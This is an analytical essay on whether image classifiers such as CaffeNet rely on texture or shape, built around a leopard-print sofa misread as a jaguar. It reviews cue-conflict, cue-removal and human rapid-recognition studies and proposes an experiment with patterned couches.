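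Buckner argues that such patterns may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real features of the world and noise. By artefacts he means useful by-products of the way a system processes its input. One of his examples is lens flare, which shows where the light was in a photograph but gets its shape and colour partly from the lens. Another comes from approximating a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves. The total overshoots next to the jump, and this overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but is misleading about how high the signal goes.

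Whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on what we want. A film director, for example, may add lens flares on purpose. A pattern also isn't an artefact just because people can't see it, since some birds see differences in plumage that are invisible to us. Buckner therefore leaves open which of the networks' hidden patterns are real. He proposes working out how each type of pattern arises, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether changing it affects what we care about.

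The print on the sofa is not an artefact in this sense, because the rosettes are on the cloth and neither the camera nor the network put them there. Another of Buckner's points fits the sofa better. He cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at meaningless images that had fooled networks and tried to guess the labels the networks had given. For most of the images, they did well above chance. This suggests that networks capture what things look like but lack the means to distinguish this from what they are. Buckner adds that nobody built this distinction into the networks or trained them to make it.

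ImageNet would be an awkward place to learn what counts as a leopard. Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun, so they introduced a tag, "rendition", for toys, drawings and other likenesses. A picture with this tag still counts as showing the class it imitates, so a stuffed leopard can be a leopard. A leopard-print sofa presumably can't, because it copies only the animal's coat, but the distinction is a fine one. All ten models they tested did worse on 410 single-label pictures with this tag than on single-label pictures in general, by 1 to 10 percentage points. So the models more often fail to apply a class that the annotators accept when the picture shows a likeness. CaffeNet made the opposite error with the sofa, applying a class that nobody would accept.

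Buckner's last test is to change the pattern and look for an effect. Changing it clearly affects neither category, since a black jaguar, whose rosettes barely show, is still a jaguar, and a sofa is still a sofa in any fabric. A classifier that changes its answer with the pattern is therefore tracking something other than the category.

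## What the networks respond to, and whether training changes it

Khurshudov thought that CaffeNet recognised big cats by their fur and used little else in the picture. His sofa was a single case in which surface and shape indicated different classes. Several research groups have since made hundreds of such pictures, or removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs, to find out which cues determine a network's answer.

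### A cat in elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the colours and surface patterns of another while keeping most of the first picture's outlines. In their best-known example, they repainted a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. A ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 71.1 per cent probability of showing a tabby. It gave the repainted version a 63.9 per cent probability of showing an Indian elephant, followed by an indri (a lemur) and a black swan.

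The full test had 16 everyday categories, including cat, chair, elephant and truck but neither sofa nor leopard. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They left 80 of these out of the score because the shape and texture categories were the same.

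The study had 97 observers across nine experiments, and ten of them judged these pictures. Each person saw a brief fixation mark, then the picture for a fraction of a second, then a burst of visual noise intended to limit further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The main text gives the display time as 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives 200, and only 200 fits the appendix's total for the length of a trial. The instructions were neutral and told people there was no right or wrong answer.

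Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among answers that match either the shape or the texture.

| Who classified the pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Another ten people were told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. They still showed a substantial shape bias, so people seem to find it hard to classify images by texture, as the networks do.

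AlexNet's result is the most relevant to the sofa, because CaffeNet closely copies AlexNet and the version of AlexNet in this experiment came from the same Berkeley collection of Caffe models. AlexNet chose the shape in more than four out of ten of the cases that counted, whereas a network that relied only on surfaces would have scored close to zero. Judging by this figure alone, CaffeNet should have been almost as likely to label a leopard-print sofa a sofa as a big cat, though it may depend on surfaces more for big cats than for the average category.

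Geirhos and colleagues also tried a simpler conflict between texture and shape. They cut a texture to the outline of an object and placed it on a white background. The resulting pictures look more like upholstery than style-transfer images do. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these pictures, but the researchers consider this result much harder to interpret because the pictures separate texture from shape less clearly.

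### Repainting the training set

Geirhos and colleagues made a repainted version of ImageNet, called Stylized-ImageNet, to find out whether the data or the network's design caused the bias. They gave each picture the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, so its surfaces no longer indicated its class but its overall shape mostly survived. After training on these pictures, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81 per cent, up from 22. The test pictures had been made with a different method of style transfer, so the increase was not simply due to familiarity with one method.

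The new training set made small patches much less useful. A BagNet classifies pictures from patches alone. With patches nine pixels across, it had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures, but for 10.0 per cent when the researchers trained and tested it on the repainted pictures.

An ordinary convolutional network can therefore learn to classify mainly by shape, contrary to Khurshudov's suggestion that its design rules this out. The researchers attribute the texture bias to the ImageNet training data. But they found a similar bias in a network trained on Open Images, another large collection, so the cause can't be unique to ImageNet.

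They also measured how the change affected ordinary performance. The last column of the table gives an error score on artificially degraded pictures, where lower is better.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Error on degraded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 73.8 |

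The network trained only on repainted pictures scored 16 points lower on ImageNet than the standard network. Some of that gap arose because it hadn't been trained on ordinary photographs, but surfaces clearly carry information about the class, as the classifier's defenders would expect. The network trained on repainted pictures was also no better than the standard one on degraded pictures overall, so a strong shape bias doesn't guarantee robustness.

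The combined training gained 0.59 points, or about 295 of the 50,000 validation images. The gain is small but exceeds the 0.1-point standard deviation that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds. So the standard network's texture-heavy rule was probably not the best one a ResNet-50 could learn, even by the benchmark's measure.

It is less clear whether the combined network fell short because it relied on texture. After its original training, it trained for 45 more rounds on a dataset twice the usual size and then 60 more on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues report no comparison network with that much extra training on ordinary pictures, and they don't report the final network's shape bias. The network lost more than half of its gains on degraded pictures in the last stage of training, and it may also have gone back to relying on texture.

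### Crops, colours and training objectives

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) provide better evidence on this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They varied the data augmentation, the random changes made to each picture during training so that the network sees many versions of it.

A standard step in training is to crop each picture at random, sometimes to as little as eight per cent of its area. A crop that small may show plenty of fur but no recognisable outline. With central crops instead, shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent in a ResNet-50 and from 28.2 to 37.5 per cent in an AlexNet, but ImageNet accuracy fell by almost six percentage points in both. The random crops were therefore improving accuracy on the benchmark while pushing the networks towards texture.

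Changing how the pictures looked reduced accuracy less. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 as Hermann and colleagues added one change after another.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent changes | 55.2% | 72.0% |
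| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The first 11 points of shape bias came with no loss of accuracy. In another comparison, ordinary training gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 21.9 per cent and an accuracy of 75.8 per cent, while a different training procedure with heavier augmentation gave 40.4 and 76.3 per cent. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can thus differ almost twofold in shape bias, so over that range the benchmark score doesn't determine which cue a network uses. Beyond that range, more shape bias came with lower accuracy in these experiments, and there the defenders can reasonably argue that the gain in accuracy justified relying on texture.

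The training objective mattered less than the augmentation. The researchers trained networks on several objectives that need no class labels, then trained a final classifier on top of each. A ResNet-50 that had learned to detect how far a picture had been rotated reached a shape bias of 32.3 per cent. Another, trained with a method called SimCLR to give similar internal descriptions to altered versions of the same picture, reached 37.0 per cent. But a network trained on ordinary labels with SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4 per cent, so the altered pictures probably explain most of SimCLR's effect. Changing the network's architecture had little effect. A network that replaced every convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, had a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, against 23.2 for the matching convolutional network.

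Shape can be easier than texture for a network to learn, even though networks tend to rely on texture. Hermann and colleagues used large letters made up of small copies of a different letter, and trained some networks to name the large letter and others the small one. AlexNet learned the large letter from fewer examples and in less time. A cue's availability, which Hermann studied in the later work on core cues and shortcuts, therefore depends on the pictures. In ordinary web photographs, an animal's coat may still be more available than its outline.

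### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the whole interpretation of the conflict pictures. Style transfer carries over colour and bits of outline along with the texture, so an answer that matches the "texture" category may not depend on texture. It also applies the texture to the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the object does. People in the original experiment answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

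Their alternative was to weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and measure the loss of accuracy. They took 800 pictures from the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- For global shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid.
- For texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail and keeps strong edges.
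- For colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| | Less global shape | Less local shape | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
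| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy after the smoothing but only 28 per cent after the finer shuffle. A network that relied only on surface patterns should have kept much more after the shuffle, since each piece is still about 37 pixels wide and shows plenty of surface. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of an object's parts. The newer training, which included stronger augmentation and six times as many rounds, raised the share of accuracy kept after the finer shuffle from 28 to 62 per cent without changing the network's design.

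However, the comparison between texture and shape is uneven. By the researchers' own measures, this kind of smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture in a sample of pictures, while the six-by-six shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape. A filter that keeps strong edges would probably also leave a leopard's dark rosettes visible. The 80 per cent score therefore comes from pictures with reduced texture, and may be weak evidence of how a network would classify a cat without its spots.

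Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from a shuffled picture over the unshuffled one. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone cut the standard ResNet-50's score to 54.0 per cent, while shuffling cut it to 6.9 per cent, so the lines could account for about half of the loss. The newer training recipe also included pictures with pieces erased or pasted in from elsewhere. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this training may help a network recognise shuffled pictures, so the rise to 62 per cent may not be purely a change in how it uses shape.

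Part of the disagreement is about words. Geirhos and colleagues count a pattern as texture if it looks statistically the same all over, even when its elements have shapes. Their "bottle texture", for example, was many bottles crowded together. Burgert and colleagues would attribute some of what this definition covers to local shape. A rosette is also a small shape that repeats across a surface, and a network that matched rosettes could classify the sofa as a jaguar whether rosettes are called texture or local shape.

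Patterned animals may be an exception. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88 per cent depended more on local shape than on texture. They list the zebra among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, along with corn, spider's web and stone wall. They don't list the big cats, but a jaguar's coat, like a zebra's, identifies the animal from a small piece.

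### Preference and reliance

One network can produce both results because the two experiments measure different things. Conflict pictures measure preference, or which cue the network follows when two cues disagree, while removing a cue measures reliance, or how much worse the network does without it.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class and reports the class with the highest total. In a photograph of a jaguar, the coat pattern adds 4 points for "jaguar" and the body's shape adds 3, while "couch" gets nothing. If we remove the coat pattern, "jaguar" still wins by 3 to 0, and if we remove the shape, it wins by 4 to 0. The network loses no accuracy either way, so by this measure it relies on neither cue. But in a photograph of a leopard-print couch, the print adds 4 points for "jaguar" and the shape adds 3 for "couch", so "jaguar" wins. The network follows texture over shape in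 this conflict, even though removing texture from ordinary photographs doesn't reduce its accuracy.

The sofa picture tests preference, because the couch's outline and its print suggest different categories. The findings on reliance therefore don't show that the print played no part in the error. The findings on preference also don't show that CaffeNet used only the spots, since the network in the example uses the couch's outline but gives the print more weight. To measure CaffeNet's reliance on the coat, someone would have to show it pictures of jaguars with the pattern removed and count how many it still recognised.

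In Khurshudov's photograph, only the sofa has the print. The complaint that style transfer paints the background therefore applies to his test only if the print filled most of the close crops his script made.

### What the shape-bias ratio hides

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict pictures. The participants got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture 42 per cent. Many of the pictures evidently lack two clear cues, so a network's answer may reflect which cue was still recognisable after the repainting.

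Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio. A network whose answers match the shape in 8 per cent of pictures and the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent, and so does one whose answers match them in 80 and 20 per cent. The ratio can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. In Hermann and colleagues' results, a rotation-trained ResNet-50 had a higher shape bias than the ordinary one, 32.3 per cent against 21.9, but its answers matched the shape hardly more often, in 14.2 per cent of pictures against 13.5. Most of the rise came from a drop in texture answers, from 48.2 to 29.8 per cent. Shape answers did increase in their most heavily augmented network, from 11.7 to 38.3 per cent.

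Kim and colleagues show the same problem by storing networks' internal numbers less and less precisely, from 32 bits down to 2. As precision fell, the ratio on the conflict pictures suggested a growing preference for shape, but a test that measures each cue separately showed that the networks were getting worse at recognising both.

The conflict test also discards every ImageNet class outside its 16 categories, which affects the measured shape bias. Kim and colleagues report that when convolutional networks chose from the full list, their top answer matched the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21 per cent. With the restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Those averages give a shape bias of 16 per cent with the full list and 40 per cent with the restricted one. CaffeNet chose from the full list in Khurshudov's test, so correcting for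 the restriction makes a texture preference look stronger there.

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a test with 20 classes. People can recognise ten of them mainly by shape, such as the hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as the strawberry and the cheetah. The shape pictures are white outlines on black, and the texture pictures consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. Each cue gets its own score,

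sensitivity = average of 1/r

where r is the rank that the network gives the correct class among all its classes. A correct first answer scores 1, a second place 0.5 and a hundredth place 0.01. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures.

The 0.49 means that the network recognises outlines of shape-dominant classes about as well as surfaces of texture-dominant ones. This does not contradict the earlier result, because no picture in the new test contains a conflict between the two cues, so the test doesn't measure which one would win. Kim and colleagues count it in the test's favour that networks trained with shape-promoting methods scored as more shape-preferring, but this assumes that the methods worked as intended. The researchers chose the cheetah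 as a texture class because people find its coat so distinctive, and a network with a balanced average over 20 classes could still rely heavily on the coat to recognise spotted cats.

### Patterns without objects

Stripes alone can be enough for a network to label an image as an animal. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, tested a standard ResNet-50 on 5,640 texture images of 47 kinds. The network classified 38.1 per cent of the striped images as zebras and another 16.9 per cent as tigers.

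Spots had a different effect. The network's most common answer for dotted and polka-dotted images was "bib", at about 25 per cent for each, and no spotted cat was among its top three answers for either. The researchers easily found several polka-dotted bibs among ImageNet's training pictures. The collection has no category for leopard print, and polka dots differ from rosettes, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would label a swatch of Khurshudov's upholstery. But it suggests that a network can learn to associate a spotted surface with cloth if its training pictures include spotted cloth, which supports Khurshudov's view that more leopard-print sofas in the training set would have helped.

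ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that an existing network had misclassified. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) report that more than 90 per cent of these photographs contain a texture other than the usual one for their class. They argue that this mismatch explains the mistakes.

The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because of how the method works. It assigns a texture to each photograph by comparing the network's probabilities for the photograph with its typical outputs for images of pure texture. If the network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, the method will tend to record a honeycomb-like texture, whatever is in the picture. Some of the 90 per cent may therefore show only that the network got these pictures wrong. As a check on the method, ten graduate students chose from four textures for each picture and agreed with it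 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But the check used ordinary ImageNet pictures, most of which networks classify correctly.

### Shape information that goes unused

A network might classify by texture because it never encodes the shape, or because its last layers give too little weight to shape information that earlier layers encode. To distinguish these possibilities, Hermann and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet, froze its settings and showed it the conflict pictures. They then trained two simple classifiers on the pooled responses of its last convolutional layer, the same stage as CaffeNet's six-by-six grid, one to identify each picture's shape category and the other to identify its texture category.

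The first classifier got the shape right for 77.9 per cent of pictures and the second got the texture right for 65.6 per cent, where guessing would give 6.25 per cent. Yet the AlexNet's own answers matched the shape for only 19.3 per cent of the pictures and the texture for 32.1 per cent. With a ResNet-50, the classifiers were more accurate on texture (80.9 per cent) than on shape (66.2 per cent), but they still got the shape right far more often than guessing would. In both networks, accuracy on shape fell in layers closer to the output.

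CaffeNet could therefore have had good evidence of a couch in its grid and still answered "jaguar". This would also explain how a network can go by texture on a conflict picture yet use shape well on ordinary ones. However, the experiment shows only that a new classifier could extract the shape after training on conflict pictures with shape labels, which AlexNet's own final layers did not get from ImageNet.

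The pictures used for retraining seem to matter a great deal. In their comparison of training objectives, Hermann and colleagues kept AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The shape bias was 29.8 per cent, close to the 28.2 per cent of a standard AlexNet. The new layers still favoured texture when trained on pictures that did not reward the use of shape. Retraining CaffeNet's final layers on furniture in many patterns would take little compute and would test whether its earlier layers already hold the information needed to recognise furniture whatever its pattern.

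Burgert and colleagues cite two papers for the finding that deeper layers contain shape features that networks don't consistently use when they classify. One is Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020).

### Larger and newer models

CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match 400 million images to their captions instead of sorting pictures into fixed classes. It came closest to people of all the models Burgert and colleagues tested. It kept 75.8 per cent of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, compared with 76.3 per cent for people, and 94.9 per cent after the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct a model towards what a picture is about and away from low-level detail. Much of the improvement doesn't need captions, though, since the ResNet-50 with newer training reached 61.8 per cent after the shuffle.

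Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart, and three of DINOv2, a large model that learned from images without labels or captions. They trained a simple ImageNet classifier on top of each. All the DINOv2 models preferred shape significantly on both the old conflict pictures and the new test. All the OpenCLIP models did so on the new test, but only one did on the old pictures. In both families, the models that recognised outlines and surfaces better also tended to classify ImageNet pictures more accurately, which is some evidence that the best classifiers use both cues.

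These results suggest that such a model is less likely to call a leopard-print sofa a jaguar, but they are averages over other objects. They also come from models that output a class or match an image with a caption. Burgert and colleagues cite *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025) as evidence that vision-language models that answer questions in words use shape in a more human-like way.

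## Whether people make the same mistake at a glance

People can study Khurshudov's photograph for as long as they like before calling CaffeNet's answer absurd, but the network processed it only once, from the first layer to the last. In the discussion under Sotala's post, the classifier's defender argued that the fair comparison is with human vision at a glance, and offered to bet that "humans often make similar mistakes in fast recognition". Experiments can test this. If people also mistake patterned couches for cats at a glance, the error is normal for fast vision and we learn little from it about networks in particular.

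### What a brief display limits

When someone looks at a picture, signals travel forward through a series of visual areas in the brain, and later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. CaffeNet passes signals only forward. To make people's vision more like CaffeNet's, experimenters show a picture for a fraction of a second and then put a mask, such as a random black-and-white pattern, in the same place. Without a mask, the brain can keep processing the picture after it disappears.

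The defender wrote that such a set-up "ensures" a single forward pass. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) are more cautious in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They write that a brief display limits the time for feedback, which researchers believe makes the brain's processing more like a network's.

People need very little time to recognise things. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which people managed similar tasks after displays of 13 milliseconds. Accuracy rose quickly as display time increased from 14 to 56 milliseconds, and more slowly from 56 to 111. Display time doesn't include the time people take to respond. Elsayed and colleagues showed their pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and then gave people more than two seconds to press a button, so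 people could think about what they had seen but couldn't look again.

The experiment with the cat in elephant skin also used a brief display and a mask, and people still followed the shape in 95.9 per cent of the answers that counted. That is strong evidence against the bet, but it isn't decisive, because the displays lasted 200 milliseconds. That is about as long as the eye normally rests on one spot, and it may leave time for some feedback.

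### Similar representations in monkeys

To support the comparison, the defender linked to a paper and summarised it as showing that networks from 2013 "rivaled primate IT cortex representations". This was probably the paper by Cadieu and colleagues, whose title uses nearly the same words. The inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last in the series of visual areas that primates use to recognise objects.

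Cadieu and colleagues made 1,960 pictures by placing computer models of objects on unrelated backgrounds, at random sizes, positions and angles. The objects came from seven categories, including animals and chairs. Two macaques saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen instead of a mask, while electrodes recorded activity in their visual cortex. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so they were not doing a categorisation task, as the defender claimed. The researchers trained simple classifiers to categorise the pictures, using either the recordings or the networks' internal responses. To make the comparison fair, they used equally small samples from each and added noise to the networks' responses.

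The best network, from 2013, supported classification about as accurately as the IT recordings did. AlexNet did worse than recordings that combined several neurons at each site and slightly better than recordings from single neurons.

Two sets of responses can support equally accurate classification and still lead to different mistakes. When Cadieu and colleagues used the best network to predict how each site in IT would respond, the predictions missed over 40 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could have explained. They also say they did not vary texture in their pictures, so the study can't show how the monkeys' neurons or the networks would have responded to a chair with an animal's coat.

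After seeing these pictures for 100 milliseconds, people classified 85 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the best network, even though the network's classifier had trained on labelled examples from the set and the people had not. So the paper also doesn't support the defender's claim that people at a glance are considerably less accurate than networks. The networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a primate's visual system, by Cadieu and colleagues' rough estimate, despite having far fewer neurons.

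The defender assumed that results from monkeys carry over to people. That seems reasonable for simple objects, since *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior* reports a correlation of 0.77 between macaques and people in how well they did on each picture. But *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reports a category that monkeys failed to learn. They could learn to separate indoor from outdoor scenes and apply the rule to new pictures, but they couldn't do this with Eastern and Western cultural objects, which people sorted well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, and people behaved more like networks trained to match images with language. CaffeNet may therefore match monkeys better than it matches people.

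### Pictures that mislead hurried people

Elsayed and colleagues tested directly whether people make the same mistakes, by altering photographs to fool networks and showing them to 38 people. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers adjusted each picture until a group of ten networks tended to choose the wrong class from the pair. They had added a layer to the front of each network to blur the picture away from its centre, as the human eye does. The changes were visible on the screen but too small to alter how an unhurried person would label the picture.

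Any visible change might make a picture harder to recognise, so for comparison the researchers also added the same change upside down. The picture is then disturbed by the same amount, but the change no longer lines up with the objects. The table counts the people who were less accurate on the altered pictures than on each kind of comparison picture. If the alterations had no effect, we would expect each column to count about half of the people.

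| Pair of classes | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the change upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the intended answer more often than chance for all three pairs of answers. This bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

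So hurried people share some of the networks' weaknesses, which supports the defender's general point, but the effect seems much smaller in people. The alterations fooled two further networks between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the pictures. If they had fooled people that often, nearly everyone should have done worse on the altered pictures, but about a third of the results in the last column show no such drop.

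The sofa also differs from these pictures because nobody adjusted its upholstery to mislead a network or a person. Elsayed and colleagues searched for changes that would mislead many networks fitted with something like a human eye, and they suspect that both the blurring and the use of several networks helped the effect carry over to people. Their result makes it more plausible that some pictures fool both people and networks, but it is weak evidence that a picture of a leopard-print sofa is one of them.

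### Whether the mistakes fall on the same pictures

A broader test gives people and networks the same large set of pictures and compares their mistakes. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, collected over a million answers from 1,472 people and five macaques. Each trial showed one of 24 objects on an unrelated background for 100 milliseconds, then immediately showed two objects to choose between.

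The researchers first averaged over all the pictures of each object to see which objects were often confused. The networks' confusions matched people's about as well as the monkeys' did, and all three often confused camels with dogs. This is the best support for the bet, because it shows that people at a glance and networks find many of the same distinctions hard.

The match was weaker for individual pictures. Rajalingham and colleagues measured how hard each picture was compared with other pictures of the same object, then correlated the results with those of the large group of people, correcting for noise. The correlation was 0.96 for a separate group of five people, 0.77 for the monkeys and 0.62 for Inception-v3, the network most similar to people. Squared, these correlations give about 92, 59 and 38 per cent of the explainable variation. Differences in the objects' size, position, angle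 and contrast did not explain the networks' shortfall. The sofa error belongs with these results because Khurshudov's complaint was about one unusual couch, not couches in general.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap between mistakes in a way that allows for chance. If two observers get shares p₁ and p₂ of the pictures right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

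c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the share actually observed is c_obs, their error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that two observers succeed and fail on the same pictures no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always do. Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of pictures by chance. If the observed figure is 84 per cent, κ is 0.5.

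Geirhos and colleagues applied this to the 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, and 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. At those values, if every observer were right 80 per cent of the time, two people would agree on about 79 per cent of pictures and a person and a network on about 70 per cent, compared with 68 per cent by chance. Consistency between people and networks was also close to zero for line drawings, which have no misleading texture, but it was higher for black silhouettes, especially for the more accurate networks.

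They also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain, with recurrent connections that process a signal repeatedly. It was then the leading model on a benchmark of similarity to primate vision, yet its κ was only 0.066 with people, compared with 0.711 with the ordinary ResNet-50. Its similarity to neural recordings therefore did not lead it to make mistakes similar to people's. Adding recurrence also did not make this network's answers more human, although we might expect it to if missing feedback explained the difference between networks and people.

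The high agreement between networks also suggests that the sofa error was not just chance. The highest κ Geirhos and colleagues found was 0.793, between two networks of different designs. A picture that was hard for CaffeNet was probably hard for other networks of its time too.

κ is calculated only from whether each answer was right, so a person who calls the sofa a rug and a network that calls it a jaguar count as agreeing. The results are also for networks available by 2020 and don't measure current models.

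### Performance and competence

The defender's demand for a like-for-like comparison resembles an argument that the psychologist Chaz Firestone later made in more detail. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows, its competence, from what it does in a particular test, its performance. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they know something about gravity. They may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. In other cases, a fairer test confirms a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried teaching one sign language, and it still failed to learn the grammar.

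CaffeNet was limited in ways that a person is not. It could not output "a sofa in leopard print", its input may have been a darkened close-up, and "studio couch" may have been a second choice that was not reported. Firestone points out that one person might call Michelangelo's *David* a man and another might call it marble, even though they see it in much the same way.

Firestone discusses a picture much like the sofa, a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. Many networks call it a golf ball, while people call it a teapot. He suggests that people would become more likely to answer "golf ball" after a brief display, and that this answer would presumably be high on their list anyway. The defender makes the same prediction about the sofa, but Firestone offers his as a conjecture and reports no test of it.

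His argument about shape is less convincing. He argues that networks could classify by shape all along, because they did so after researchers trained them on repainted pictures. But retraining shows that a network can learn to classify by shape, not that it could already do so. The frozen AlexNet is better evidence, because its convolutional layers already contained shape information that had little effect on its answers.

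The distinction can also make the network look better by lowering our estimate of human ability. Someone with time to study the sofa can look again at the legs and cushions, and part of their success may come from that second look. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated view of human ability. The remedy is to test people under the network's limits, as the elephant-skin experiment did.

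Even if constraints explain the whole error, they excuse it only when CaffeNet is judged as a model of human vision. A furniture shop has to use the label the program prints, so shape information that never reaches the output doesn't help the shop.

### Fewer mistakes overall

The defender also argued that, even if the bet failed, people make more mistakes in total. Whether they do depends on the test. Doing well on ImageNet requires knowing names such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Many people don't know them, so Elsayed and colleagues merged its classes into broader ones. On broad categories, people did better than networks both in Cadieu and colleagues' experiment and on the silhouettes, where people averaged 75 per cent and networks 54. The defender later conceded that people presumably still make fewer mistakes in basic recognition, which surely includes telling a sofa from a jaguar.

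Suppose a network does make fewer mistakes than a person. The person misnames ten pictures out of 100, always confusing similar animals, while the network misnames five, including two sofas that it calls jaguars. If all mistakes are equally serious, the network is the better choice. But if confusing two animals counts as 1 point and confusing furniture with an animal counts as 10, the person scores 10 and the network scores 23, which is worse. Robbins, in *AI’s vision problem*, gives the more serious example of a self-driving car that mistakes a vandalised stop sign for an advertisement. A low number of mistakes is a good reason to use a classifier when all mistakes are about equally serious, but it doesn't make any single answer correct.

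Unusual mistakes can also have an advantage that the defender did not mention. If a person and a network are each wrong on 20 per cent of pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both wrong on only 4 per cent. A person who checks the network's answers would then catch most of its errors, but would catch none if they both went wrong on the same pictures.

### A test with patterned furniture

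Researchers could settle the bet with pictures much closer to Khurshudov's. They could photograph, say, 40 couches in plain cloth and then in leopard print. They would also need a third version that keeps the print's colours and contrast but breaks up the rosettes, for the same reason that Elsayed and colleagues turned their changes upside down. Mixing in pictures of real leopards and jaguars would make "big cat" a sensible answer.

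Each person would see only one version of each couch, so that they couldn't recognise it from an earlier trial. Each display would last between about 20 and 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. People would choose from written names instead of icons, and would also give a second choice. The networks would get the same pictures, correctly scaled and not cropped to the fabric. They would answer once from the same short list and once from all 1,000 classes.

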